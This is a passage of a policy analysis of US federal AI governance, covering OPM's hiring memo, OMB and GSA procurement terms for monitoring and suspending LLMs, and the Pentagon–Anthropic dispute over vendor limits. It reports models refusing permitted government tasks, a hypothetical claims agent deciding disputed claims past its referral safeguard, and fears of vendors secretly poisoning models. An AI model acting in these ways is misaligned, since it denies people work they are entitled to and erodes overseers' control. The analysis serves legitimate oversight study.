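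Hiring decisions and pre-employment screening are on OMB's presumed list. Kupor nevertheless considers four kinds of use to be generally not high-impact:

- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions;
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, for instance by screening and summarizing résumés;
- checking a file for missing documents before a job offer;
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate.

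He reasons that AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. The inquiry is "functional, not formal" because it depends on whether the official's own review justifies the decision, so human oversight alone doesn't exempt the tool. For example, an official who reads an AI summary of a résumé, checks it against the application and records her own reasons has supplied the justification herself.

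Under the same test, some uses are high-impact even when an official signs every decision. If officials in practice approve the AI's conclusions without reading the underlying record, or write reasons that only restate the AI's, the agency must apply the minimum practices. A candidate's score also counts as high-impact if nobody can trace it to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers.

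Under Kupor's memo, agencies using tools that aren't high-impact must still verify that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly and is accessible to disabled applicants, and they must keep each hiring action auditable. OPM wrote the memo in consultation with OMB, but the memo's conclusions aren't OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails where the two documents conflict. An appendix includes model wording for a determination and for a waiver request, with instructions to keep the two in separate documents.

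Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomes the clear instructions but objects to the result. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that Anex-Ries finds the treatment of applicant evaluations most striking. A tool can assess a candidate, write a summary and make a recommendation that strongly influences who gets the job, and the agency may still not have to test it or monitor it for adverse effects. Anex-Ries stresses that a high-impact label doesn't forbid a tool, and OPM's memo makes the same point.

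OPM's standard is demanding on paper. An official screening résumés has to consider the whole package and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. This is a reasonable definition of independent judgment, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of saving time. An official who does all this for 300 applicants saves little time by having the AI's summaries. If she reads closely only the applications that the AI puts at the top, she saves days, but the AI has in effect rejected the others and the use should count as high-impact. The agency has to notice which of these is happening, but classifying the use as not high-impact removes requirements, including the continuing monitoring that would make the agency check.

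The hiring memo doesn't apply to benefits, but its reasoning would count against the fraud unit. Investigators may read every file they receive, but they never see the claims the tool ranked low, and a score from a vendor's secret model can't be traced to published criteria. Under OPM's test, an investigator's signature alone wouldn't stop that score from being a principal basis for the decision.

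## What do US procurement rules and contract clauses bind vendors to?

An OMB memo, like a presidential directive, binds a company only through its contract, which may require less than OMB wanted. When the vendor of the fraud-scoring tool needed several weeks to repair its update, M-25-21 required the benefits agency to stop using the score but set no deadline for the vendor's repair. An agency that didn't ask for test access in the contract can't get it later by citing a memo.

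Since autumn 2026, agencies have had a standard clause that covers some controllability requirements in contracts involving large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, issued the clause, which gives agencies the right to test a model, receive warnings about some changes and suspend its use.

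### What OMB tells agencies to put in contracts

OMB's main purchasing memo is M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, issued the same day in April 2025 as M-25-21. It applies to purchases that agencies put out for bids from about October 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. It doesn't cover national security systems or AI inside common commercial products.

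Several terms in M-25-22 would help an agency monitor or correct a system. Contracts for high-impact AI must let the agency carry out the minimum practices. The agency also needs the right to test and monitor the system regularly during the contract, and OMB wants vendors to give notice before they add new AI features. Terms against vendor lock-in, such as the right to move data and models to another supplier, help indirectly, because an agency is more willing to stop a bad system if it can replace it. Vendors also need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its nonpublic data.

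M-25-22 leaves the exact wording to each agency, so two agencies could buy the same model and get different rights, depending on their lawyers and bargaining power.

OMB memo M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out the president's order on "woke AI" and covers only LLMs. It turns the order's two principles into purchasing requirements. A model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty ("truth-seeking"), and it should not slant its answers toward a political doctrine ("ideological neutrality"). Vendors have to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, instructions for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as test results, but OMB advises them not to demand a model's parameters.

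These requirements mostly concern steerability, since they set objectives for the model's behavior. The documents and the reporting channel also help with monitoring. The main tool for correction is financial. The order requires contracts to charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time. OMB also wants contracts to make compliance material to payment. That wording helps the government under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages against a company that knowingly bills for work that breaches a material requirement.

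### Who has to accept GSA's clause

GSA issued its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, as a class deviation, which is an authorized departure from an agency's procurement regulation for a whole category of contracts. An agency can use a class deviation before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use the clause as soon as GSA published it in late September, though its effective date was 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. The clause remains GSA policy until the agency rescinds it or replaces it with a formal rule, and GSA has given no dates for that rule.

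The clause can apply to purchases by agencies other than GSA, because they also order from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts with prices and terms that GSA has negotiated. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in an update due on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Vendors already on the Schedule receive such updates as a "mass modification", a standard amendment that they are asked to accept. On the first draft, another law firm, Bradley (2026), advised vendors to negotiate during the 60 days before acceptance, since those who accepted without analysis would probably lose the chance.

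Wiley lists chatbots, AI agents and office software with LLM features among the products covered. The LLM must be a material feature of the product, and government data must go into it or come out of it. The clause is treated as deleted from a contract if the vendor uses LLMs only in its internal systems. When it applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor can't rely on click-through terms that let it change the model without telling anyone.

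This scope doesn't match OMB's idea of high-impact AI. The clause would cover a chatbot that summarizes staff meetings but not a conventional statistical model that ranks benefit claims for fraud, because that model contains no LLM, even though OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact. GSA wrote the clause, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", to safeguard data, so whether it applies doesn't depend on how much a bad decision could harm a claimant.

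Many agencies buy AI from an integrator, a company that builds a product on someone else's model. The integrator signs the contract with the government and must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM processing government data. It must also make "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors and keep evidence that it did. If the integrator discovers a material violation of the clause, it must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours.

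The rules on foreign control include a partial exception for open models. Will reports that integrators don't have to pass these rules down to the developers of "fully open" models or to open-source components, but the exception doesn't cover "open-weight" models. Under GSA's definition, the developer of a fully open model must publish its architecture, parameters, code and data. An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public. This distinction is reasonable for security, since outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for tampering. But many of the most capable downloadable models are only open-weight, and their developers may have no contract with the integrator.

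### What the agency can see

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the terms that matter most for monitoring. For AI agents, the vendor must provide a summary of the recorded intermediate actions, the sources the system retrieved, its choices between models and any access by human reviewers. The agency gets this summary and an administrative audit trail through a documented software interface. A caseworker handling a complaint about the claims agent could use these records to check whether the agent ever opened a specialist's letter.

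The duty covers these functions only "to the extent the system performs and records" them, in Zava's paraphrase, so it is weaker than a rule requiring every agent to log every step. If a required capability doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer a temporary substitute. The clause also includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This limit is sensible because a model's written explanation of a refusal may not match its actual cause, while a record of the files the model opened is a matter of fact.

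The agency can also run its own automated tests, which Will quotes as covering "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content," and anything else the government chooses. According to Zava, the agency may test the system as deployed and configured for its users, and the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. A vendor's demonstration on a separate copy of the model could miss faults caused by the agency's own settings. But an agency needs its own tests to use this right, and writing good tests for disability claims takes staff who understand both the claims and the software.

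The vendor also has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safeguards or behavioral constraints, or makes the model less truthful or less capable. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects found. The seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, so an agency may learn about it only after the model has been deciding claims for weeks. If the vendor never checks whether an update weakened a safeguard, the seven days might never begin. M-25-22's request for notice *before* new features arrive is better in this respect, though it covers additions to a product more clearly than a decline in an existing one.

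Agencies get earlier warning when a vendor retires or replaces a model. The vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old model and its successor side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the model, the integrator must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. Zava gives a current example of an integrator relying on another company's model. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire one of its models on 30 November, which left customers 61 days to move anything an integrator had promised them.

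### What the agency can stop or change

The government keeps the right to suspend use of an LLM "at any time", without having to show that the model failed. The benefits agency could therefore suspend the model on a suspicion, before investigating, without breaching its contract with the vendor.

The right to suspend doesn't guarantee a technical means of stopping, such as a control that also halts refusal letters the claims agent has already queued. Neither Will nor Zava mentions a duty to build such a control or a right to restore an earlier version of the model. Neither reports that the clause uses the words "controllability" or "steerability", though this hasn't been confirmed. An agency that needs a stop function or the ability to restore an earlier version should therefore write that into its own order.

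On steering, the vendor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government set this objective for every buyer, and it doesn't give the benefits agency a right to have the model weigh medical evidence in a particular way. Wiley describes a duty more useful for that purpose, which requires the vendor to supply guidance, documentation and the technical means where compliance depends on how an agency configures the LLM.

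The table matches the clause's main terms to the ability each one supports.

| Term | Main limit | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an agent's recorded actions | Only what the system performs and records | Monitoring |
| Testing by the government | Vendor owes best efforts to provide tools | Monitoring |
| Notice of harmful changes within seven days | Runs from when the vendor identifies the change | Monitoring |
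| Access to a successor model for 30 or 15 days | Vendor owes reasonable efforts | Monitoring, before a change |
| Suspension at any time | No reported duty to build a stop function | Correction |
| Termination for cause, with decommissioning costs | Vendor's share capped at 25% of the order | Correction, by ending the contract |
| Accurate and objective answers | Vendor owes reasonable efforts; the objective is the same for all agencies | Steering |

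Most of the terms in the table concern monitoring. The two terms on correction let an agency stop using a model or stop paying for it, but neither requires the vendor to repair it. Agencies have to rely on ordinary contract law for repairs. Under the government's usual terms for commercial purchases, an agency can reject work that doesn't meet the contract, ask the vendor to redo it at no extra charge, or pay less. These remedies all depend on the contract stating what the work had to achieve.

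### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told contracting officers to insert the clause in every solicitation and contract "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The clause also covered AI that a contractor only used to do its work, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* points out, so an engineering firm could have come under it by using a chatbot to draft a report. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) identified new requirements on AI sources, intellectual property, data, change management and performance, all of which would override commercial license terms. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to this breadth and suggested tiered duties based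 on the type of AI use.

The second draft, on 17 June, narrowed the clause to LLMs that process government data. It excluded LLMs in common products, such as word processors, and LLMs incidental to a contract's main purpose. But it also extended the clause from Schedule contracts to all contracts that GSA administers, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the protections vendors gained: an exception for trade secrets in the documentation duties, a cap on decommissioning costs, and written notice with a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.

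Robles (2026) reported in July, in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, that contractors thought this draft was better but still wanted changes. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. One complaint concerned the supply chain, because the June draft's duties applied to every developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that some of these might not be party to the main contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A developer who has released a model online for free has no reason to sign a federal subcontract. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

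GSA largely accepted that argument. In the final clause, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the integrator must use best efforts to vet them. The foreign-control exception for fully open models is also new, but it is narrower than the industry wanted. The software group BSA had asked GSA to remove the foreign restrictions on open-source components altogether.

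Companies also disliked the draft's language on political neutrality. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the draft, and lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed parts. The final clause mostly drops that term, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", and instead requires factual answers. This makes the steering requirement easier to test, because engineers can check a model's answers against known facts but may disagree about whether an answer is partisan. As part of monitoring, the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content".

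Another change may make monitoring harder. GSA's final definition of "data outputs", a category of government data, excludes "technical system-level generated information". The law firm Alston & Bird reports that commenters had asked GSA to exclude logs and metadata. Vendors have a fair case, because raw logs can reveal how their products work and can contain several customers' records together. But after a week of frequent refusals, an investigator may want those logs. Under the final clause, the investigator can ask for the summary of recorded actions but may not be able to claim the underlying logs as the government's data.

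GSA made two other changes in the government's favor. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that the agency needed a performance issue to suspend and had to resume once the vendor had dealt with it. The final text contains neither condition. It also expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, reversing much of the June draft's exception for office software.

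The final clause keeps a vague standard for when vendors must report harmful changes. It requires notice of a "material change that materially increases" bias, although the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) had objected to the term "material change" in the June draft. Vendors update LLMs often, and a small shift in behavior may be unimportant to a travel office but serious for a benefits agency. The vendor first judges what is material, usually without knowing which cases the agency cares about.

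A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was "thoughtfully integrating stakeholder feedback" and had tried to reduce duplicative burdens. Some commenters were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

### An update that weakens a safeguard

Suppose the benefits agency buys its claims agent from an integrator through GSA, in a $2 million order that includes the clause. The agent handles 400 claims a day. One safeguard makes it refer a claim to a caseworker whenever two doctors disagree about the applicant. The order requires it to refer at least 95% of such claims.

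On 1 March the integrator installs an update that makes the agent faster and more confident. On 12 March its engineers discover that the agent now decides many of the disputed claims by itself. The integrator has seven days to notify the agency and does so on the last day, 19 March. By then the agent has processed about 7,200 claims with the weaker safeguard.

The agency suspends the agent that afternoon and gives the incoming claims to caseworkers. It then runs its own test on the deployed system, using 200 old claims with conflicting medical letters. The agent refers 140 of them, or 70%. The agency also asks for the action records since 1 March, to find the disputed claims that no caseworker saw. The records help the agency decide which refusals to reopen, but it has to reopen them itself, at its own expense.

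If the integrator had called the update a new minor version, it would have had to make reasonable efforts to give the agency 15 days with access to both versions. The agency could then have run the same 200 claims before the switch. A vendor that changes a model but keeps its name and version number could argue that it replaced nothing and owed only the later notice. A careful agency would therefore define in its order what counts as a new version.

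The agency gives the integrator written notice that the agent no longer meets the 95% requirement, and 30 days to fix the problem. The integrator can't restore the old model because its developer has withdrawn it, and revised instructions raise referrals only to 85%. The agency then terminates the order for cause, the equivalent, in commercial contracts, of termination for default.

Decommissioning the agent costs $700,000, mostly for exporting case records, disconnecting the agent from the payment system and verifying that the integrator has deleted the agency's data. The clause caps the integrator's share at 25% of the order, or $500,000, leaving the agency to pay $200,000. On an $80,000 pilot order, the cap would be $20,000, even if disconnecting the agent cost almost as much as in the larger project. The cap applies to decommissioning costs, so the agency would claim the extra price of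 a replacement vendor separately under the ordinary termination rules.

Without the 95% requirement, the agency might have no clear cause for termination. As Will and Zava describe the clause, it requires a vendor to *report* a weakened safeguard, but neither describes a general ban on weakening one. An integrator that sent its notice on time might therefore have broken no term. The agency could still end the order for convenience, but it would probably bear the whole $700,000.

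A vendor that hid the change would be in a worse position, because late notice would itself breach the clause. If the vendor knew about the breach and kept sending invoices, the government could consider a False Claims Act case, but it would have to prove what the vendor knew and that the breach was material to payment.

### Contracts that the clause doesn't reach

An agency that buys AI without a GSA contract, or under an older, unmodified one, gets these rights only if it writes its own terms. M-25-22 and M-26-04 still set out what civilian agencies should ask for, but a vendor can refuse, and an agency that badly wants the product may accept the refusal.

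A rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchasing by nearly all executive agencies, would close much of this gap. As of early December 2026, the FAR appears to have no government-wide AI clause. The administration is rewriting the whole regulation and published its first proposed rules in June. *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (Wakeman, 2026) describes changes in areas ranging from contract protests to security requirements. Bradley expected AI rulemaking to follow GSA's clause. One advantage of waiting is that GSA can learn which terms vendors meet before every agency has to use them. In the meantime, an agency's rights over an LLM depend partly on which purchasing route it chose.

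The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance on buying AI covers truthfulness and neutrality, the subjects of M-26-04. A military buyer that follows it will have grounds to object to a slanted answer, but would still have to negotiate separately for action records, a stop function or advance notice of an update.

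## May a vendor keep control over AI that a government uses?

GSA's clause lets an agency test and suspend a model, but a vendor may also want some control, such as prohibiting certain uses, training the model to refuse certain requests, or keeping the ability to switch it off. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has had a policy of rejecting contract limits on lawful uses. In June, President Trump went further in NSPM-11, ordering national security agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system they depend on.

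### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's two limits

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a term bars the vendor from restricting lawful government uses. Judge Rita Lin describes the directive and the months of negotiation around it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

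The order ruled out terms that the Pentagon had accepted. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance with those limits in place.

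In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits. The company agreed to drop most of them, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another vendor.

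Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He later wrote that the military must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. At least on weapons, the argument was mostly about future uses. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon isn't publicly known to be using Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

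Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

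Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

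### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The statutes are similar, but some of their differences matter for the rulings.

| | California ruling, 27 August 2026 | Appeals ruling, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, on the Pentagon's national security systems | Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 supply chain act |
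| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it | Much the same list, plus extracting data, ending "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Must the conduct be hostile or covert? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The government acted on the refusal of a contract term |
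| Notice to the company | Unconstitutionally late | Prompt enough |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Lin relied heavily on the government's statements and the timing of its actions. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance". Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the four-page memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before the public dispute. On 4 March, a day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

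Lin also examined what Anthropic could do to a model that the military was already using. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model deployed on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users type into it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version before delivery. Lin answered that many software vendors could do the same, and that nothing in the record suggested Anthropic would.

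In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered a different kind of vendor influence. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

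CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority applied the statute to this influence. The majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On those meanings, a vendor that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the model's design to deny a function, whatever the vendor's reasons.

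Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts" by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The dissent is more convincing on the statute. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and the majority's neutral meaning could cover many ordinary software licenses. The majority has a better case on the practical danger, because software that refuses an urgent request leaves a soldier without help whether a saboteur or a careful engineer caused the refusal. But any model with undisclosed refusals poses that danger, and a buyer can reduce it by testing the model. At oral argument, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according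 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

The two courts also seem to have drawn different conclusions from the same episode. Katsas treated the dispute over the overseas operation as a reason for doubt. Lin found evidence only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with another contractor. The company had done nothing to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

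On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required before an exclusion. The law lets an agency head delay notice for an urgent national security reason, and the majority was satisfied that Anthropic had a fair chance to respond afterward.

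The case was still open in mid-November, according to the litigation database Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case, the exclusion under the 2018 act stands, even though Lin found the other designation unlawful.

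### What the ban on vendor interference covers

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, while both cases were pending, and neither designation is based on it. The memorandum addresses the same fear in more general terms, requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to interfere with a system on which "our men and women depend" for their missions. The ban could therefore cover a company that has never threatened to use that capability.

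Suppose an Army intelligence unit uses a vendor's model to translate intercepted radio messages. The vendor could influence the unit's work in at least four ways.

| Kind of influence | Example | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | The vendor cuts off the model from its own offices | Yes |
| Usage limit in the contract | The vendor's terms forbid using the translations to choose targets | Probably not |
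| Refusal trained into the model | The model won't translate messages that describe torture | Unclear; probably not if the unit knew of it when it accepted the model |
| Security update | The vendor replaces a component that hackers could exploit | Only if the change is material and the government hasn't approved it |

Remote shutdown is the clearest case, but even there the ban is hard to apply. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can always turn it off, and a promise not to do so doesn't remove that ability. Yet the White House allows agencies to comply "through contractual clauses or other means", so it apparently accepts such a promise as compliance. Moving the model to a commercial cloud stops the model maker from shutting it down but lets the cloud company do so, and the cloud company is also a "commercial entity". The strictest reading of the ban would therefore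 require hardware that the government runs itself.

The exception for federal "knowledge and approval" is also ambiguous. It directly follows "materially modify", so on the most natural grammatical reading it applies only to modifications. On that reading, an agency couldn't let a vendor keep an emergency stop even if the agency wanted one. In his half of the commentary with Horowitz, Nguyen reads the exception as also covering disabling and degrading. His reading is more workable because it would let an agency approve in advance the server shutdowns that a cloud company sometimes needs for repairs.

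A usage limit in a contract doesn't fit the ban's wording well, because the software keeps running even if the government breaks the limit. If the Army used a translation to choose a target, the vendor could complain or sue, but it could normally win only money. Michael's memo nevertheless called Anthropic's terms an "operational veto", and an official who took that view could argue that they "prevent use". The better view is that the "any lawful use" policy excludes such limits but the ban doesn't. The difference matters to intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, because Hegseth's order doesn't bind them and the public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention "any lawful use".

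Whether a trained refusal "degrades" a model depends on the baseline. A model that has always refused to translate descriptions of torture is no worse than when the unit accepted it, but it is worse than a model without the refusal. The unit may first discover this when it intercepts a message about a prisoner. A refusal that the vendor hid, or added to a later version without disclosing it, would come much closer to a material modification without the government's knowledge.

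Security updates are the one kind of vendor influence that the government usually wants. Under the ban, a vendor may make small fixes freely but needs approval for material ones. The ban doesn't specify who approves them, how quickly, or what counts as material. It also doesn't cover a vendor that stops supplying new versions, which may be the strongest power a vendor has left. The memorandum addresses that power by bringing in several competing suppliers.

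### Must a mission system depend on a company's consent?

The government's strongest argument is that an officer may not have time to get a vendor's permission and shouldn't need it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's limits. An officer with minutes to act can't wait for a company's lawyers to approve an exception, even if they would agree. Requiring approval also gives a company that answers to its owners a say over an officer who answers, through the chain of command, to an elected president. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

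This is a good reason to refuse a remote switch, or any limit that a vendor can change during an operation, but a weaker reason to refuse a limit that both sides wrote down beforehand. An officer who knows that the contract excludes a use can plan around it, and the Pentagon can buy another model for that use. The government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. A contract could address that worry by fixing the limits for its whole term.

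In defense of Anthropic's proposed limits, Amodei told the Pentagon that they came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A model may not work for a use that is lawful. An "any lawful use" term gives the Pentagon authority to choose such a use, but the Pentagon still has to find out whether the model is good enough for it. The weapons directive requires realistic testing before use, but testers could do this better if they had the maker's list of known failures.

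A contractual limit is, however, a weaker safeguard against misuse than it seems. Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and Judge Lin found that the company can't enforce its military usage policy by technical means. If an agency used the model for mass surveillance, the company would probably learn of it from a leak, if at all. The limit would mainly give lawyers inside the agency a written reason to object. Another vendor's limits might also be unwise, since a company could restrict a government's use to protect its sales in another country.

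### When control over the vendor helps operators, and when it doesn't

Control over the vendor often helps the people who operate a system. If the translation model can't change without approval, the Army's analysts use the version it tested, and what they learned in training about the model's mistakes stays true. Requiring vendors to disclose refusals would help for the same reason.

But NSPM-11's definition of controllability also includes taking corrective action, and some corrections require the maker. Suppose the analysts discover that the model translates one dialect's word for "wedding party" as "convoy". They can stop using the model for that dialect or add an instruction about the word. If neither is enough, someone has to retrain the model. Lin notes that Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. A unit whose department has excluded the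 maker can still switch the model off, but it can no longer get the maker to retrain it.

As with the claims agent, waiting for approval can delay a vendor's repair. A slow approval process is dangerous if the vendor has no duty to warn the unit of mistakes. The delay is reasonable as long as the vendor can warn the unit at once, because the analysts can set the dialect aside while the Army tests the new version.

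The Anthropic dispute may make such warnings rarer. The Pentagon cited an executive's question about its use of Claude as evidence of hostility. Another vendor may now decide not to ask whether its model is being used for a job it does badly. In a brief that Lin cites, 38 people who work at major AI companies said the government's actions threatened to chill "professional debate" about AI's risks. They supported Anthropic and work in its industry, but the government's actions do give vendors a reason to stay quiet.

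### Signs of a workable compromise

The arrangement that the Pentagon rejected already contained most of a compromise. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. According to Judge Lin, its main features were:

- Anthropic delivered a fixed model and had no access to it afterward;
- cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model before approving it;
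- a built-in monitor scored the risk of users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene;
- the contract still prohibited the two disputed uses.

The first three features would largely satisfy the ban on vendor interference, and only the fourth conflicts with "any lawful use". Even the refusals can be fixed with the vendor's help. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with it and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

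OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Lin's opinion mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on, which suggests that the Pentagon will accept some vendor safeguards if they come in a different form. Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost its government business. The opinion doesn't explain how the layer works or whether the Pentagon can turn it off, so the layer isn't yet evidence of a workable compromise.

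The government and Anthropic have also kept working together outside the disputed contract. In April 2026 the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it, according to news reports that Lin cites. As of mid-November, the appeals docket showed no settlement.

Anthropic's two limits may need different solutions. The company based its weapons limit on what current models can do reliably, so a contract could let the limit lapse once a model passes tests that both sides chose in advance. The surveillance limit rests on a claim that the law is out of date, which no test can settle. Nguyen argues that the authority to set such limits belongs with Congress. But as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

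## Who checks US agencies, and what happens if they fail?

Most of the people who can stop a badly controlled AI system work for the agency that uses it. Auditors can demand records and publish what they find, but can only recommend a shutdown. In 2025 and 2026, auditors found agencies that had missed deadlines, failed to track their AI or skipped security approval.

### Who can order a stop

In one version of the earlier fraud score example, the benefits agency classified the score as not high-impact and skipped the minimum practices. An employee who thinks the score is harming honest claimants could report the problem to several oversight bodies.

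| Checker | Can it stop the tool? | What it can do |
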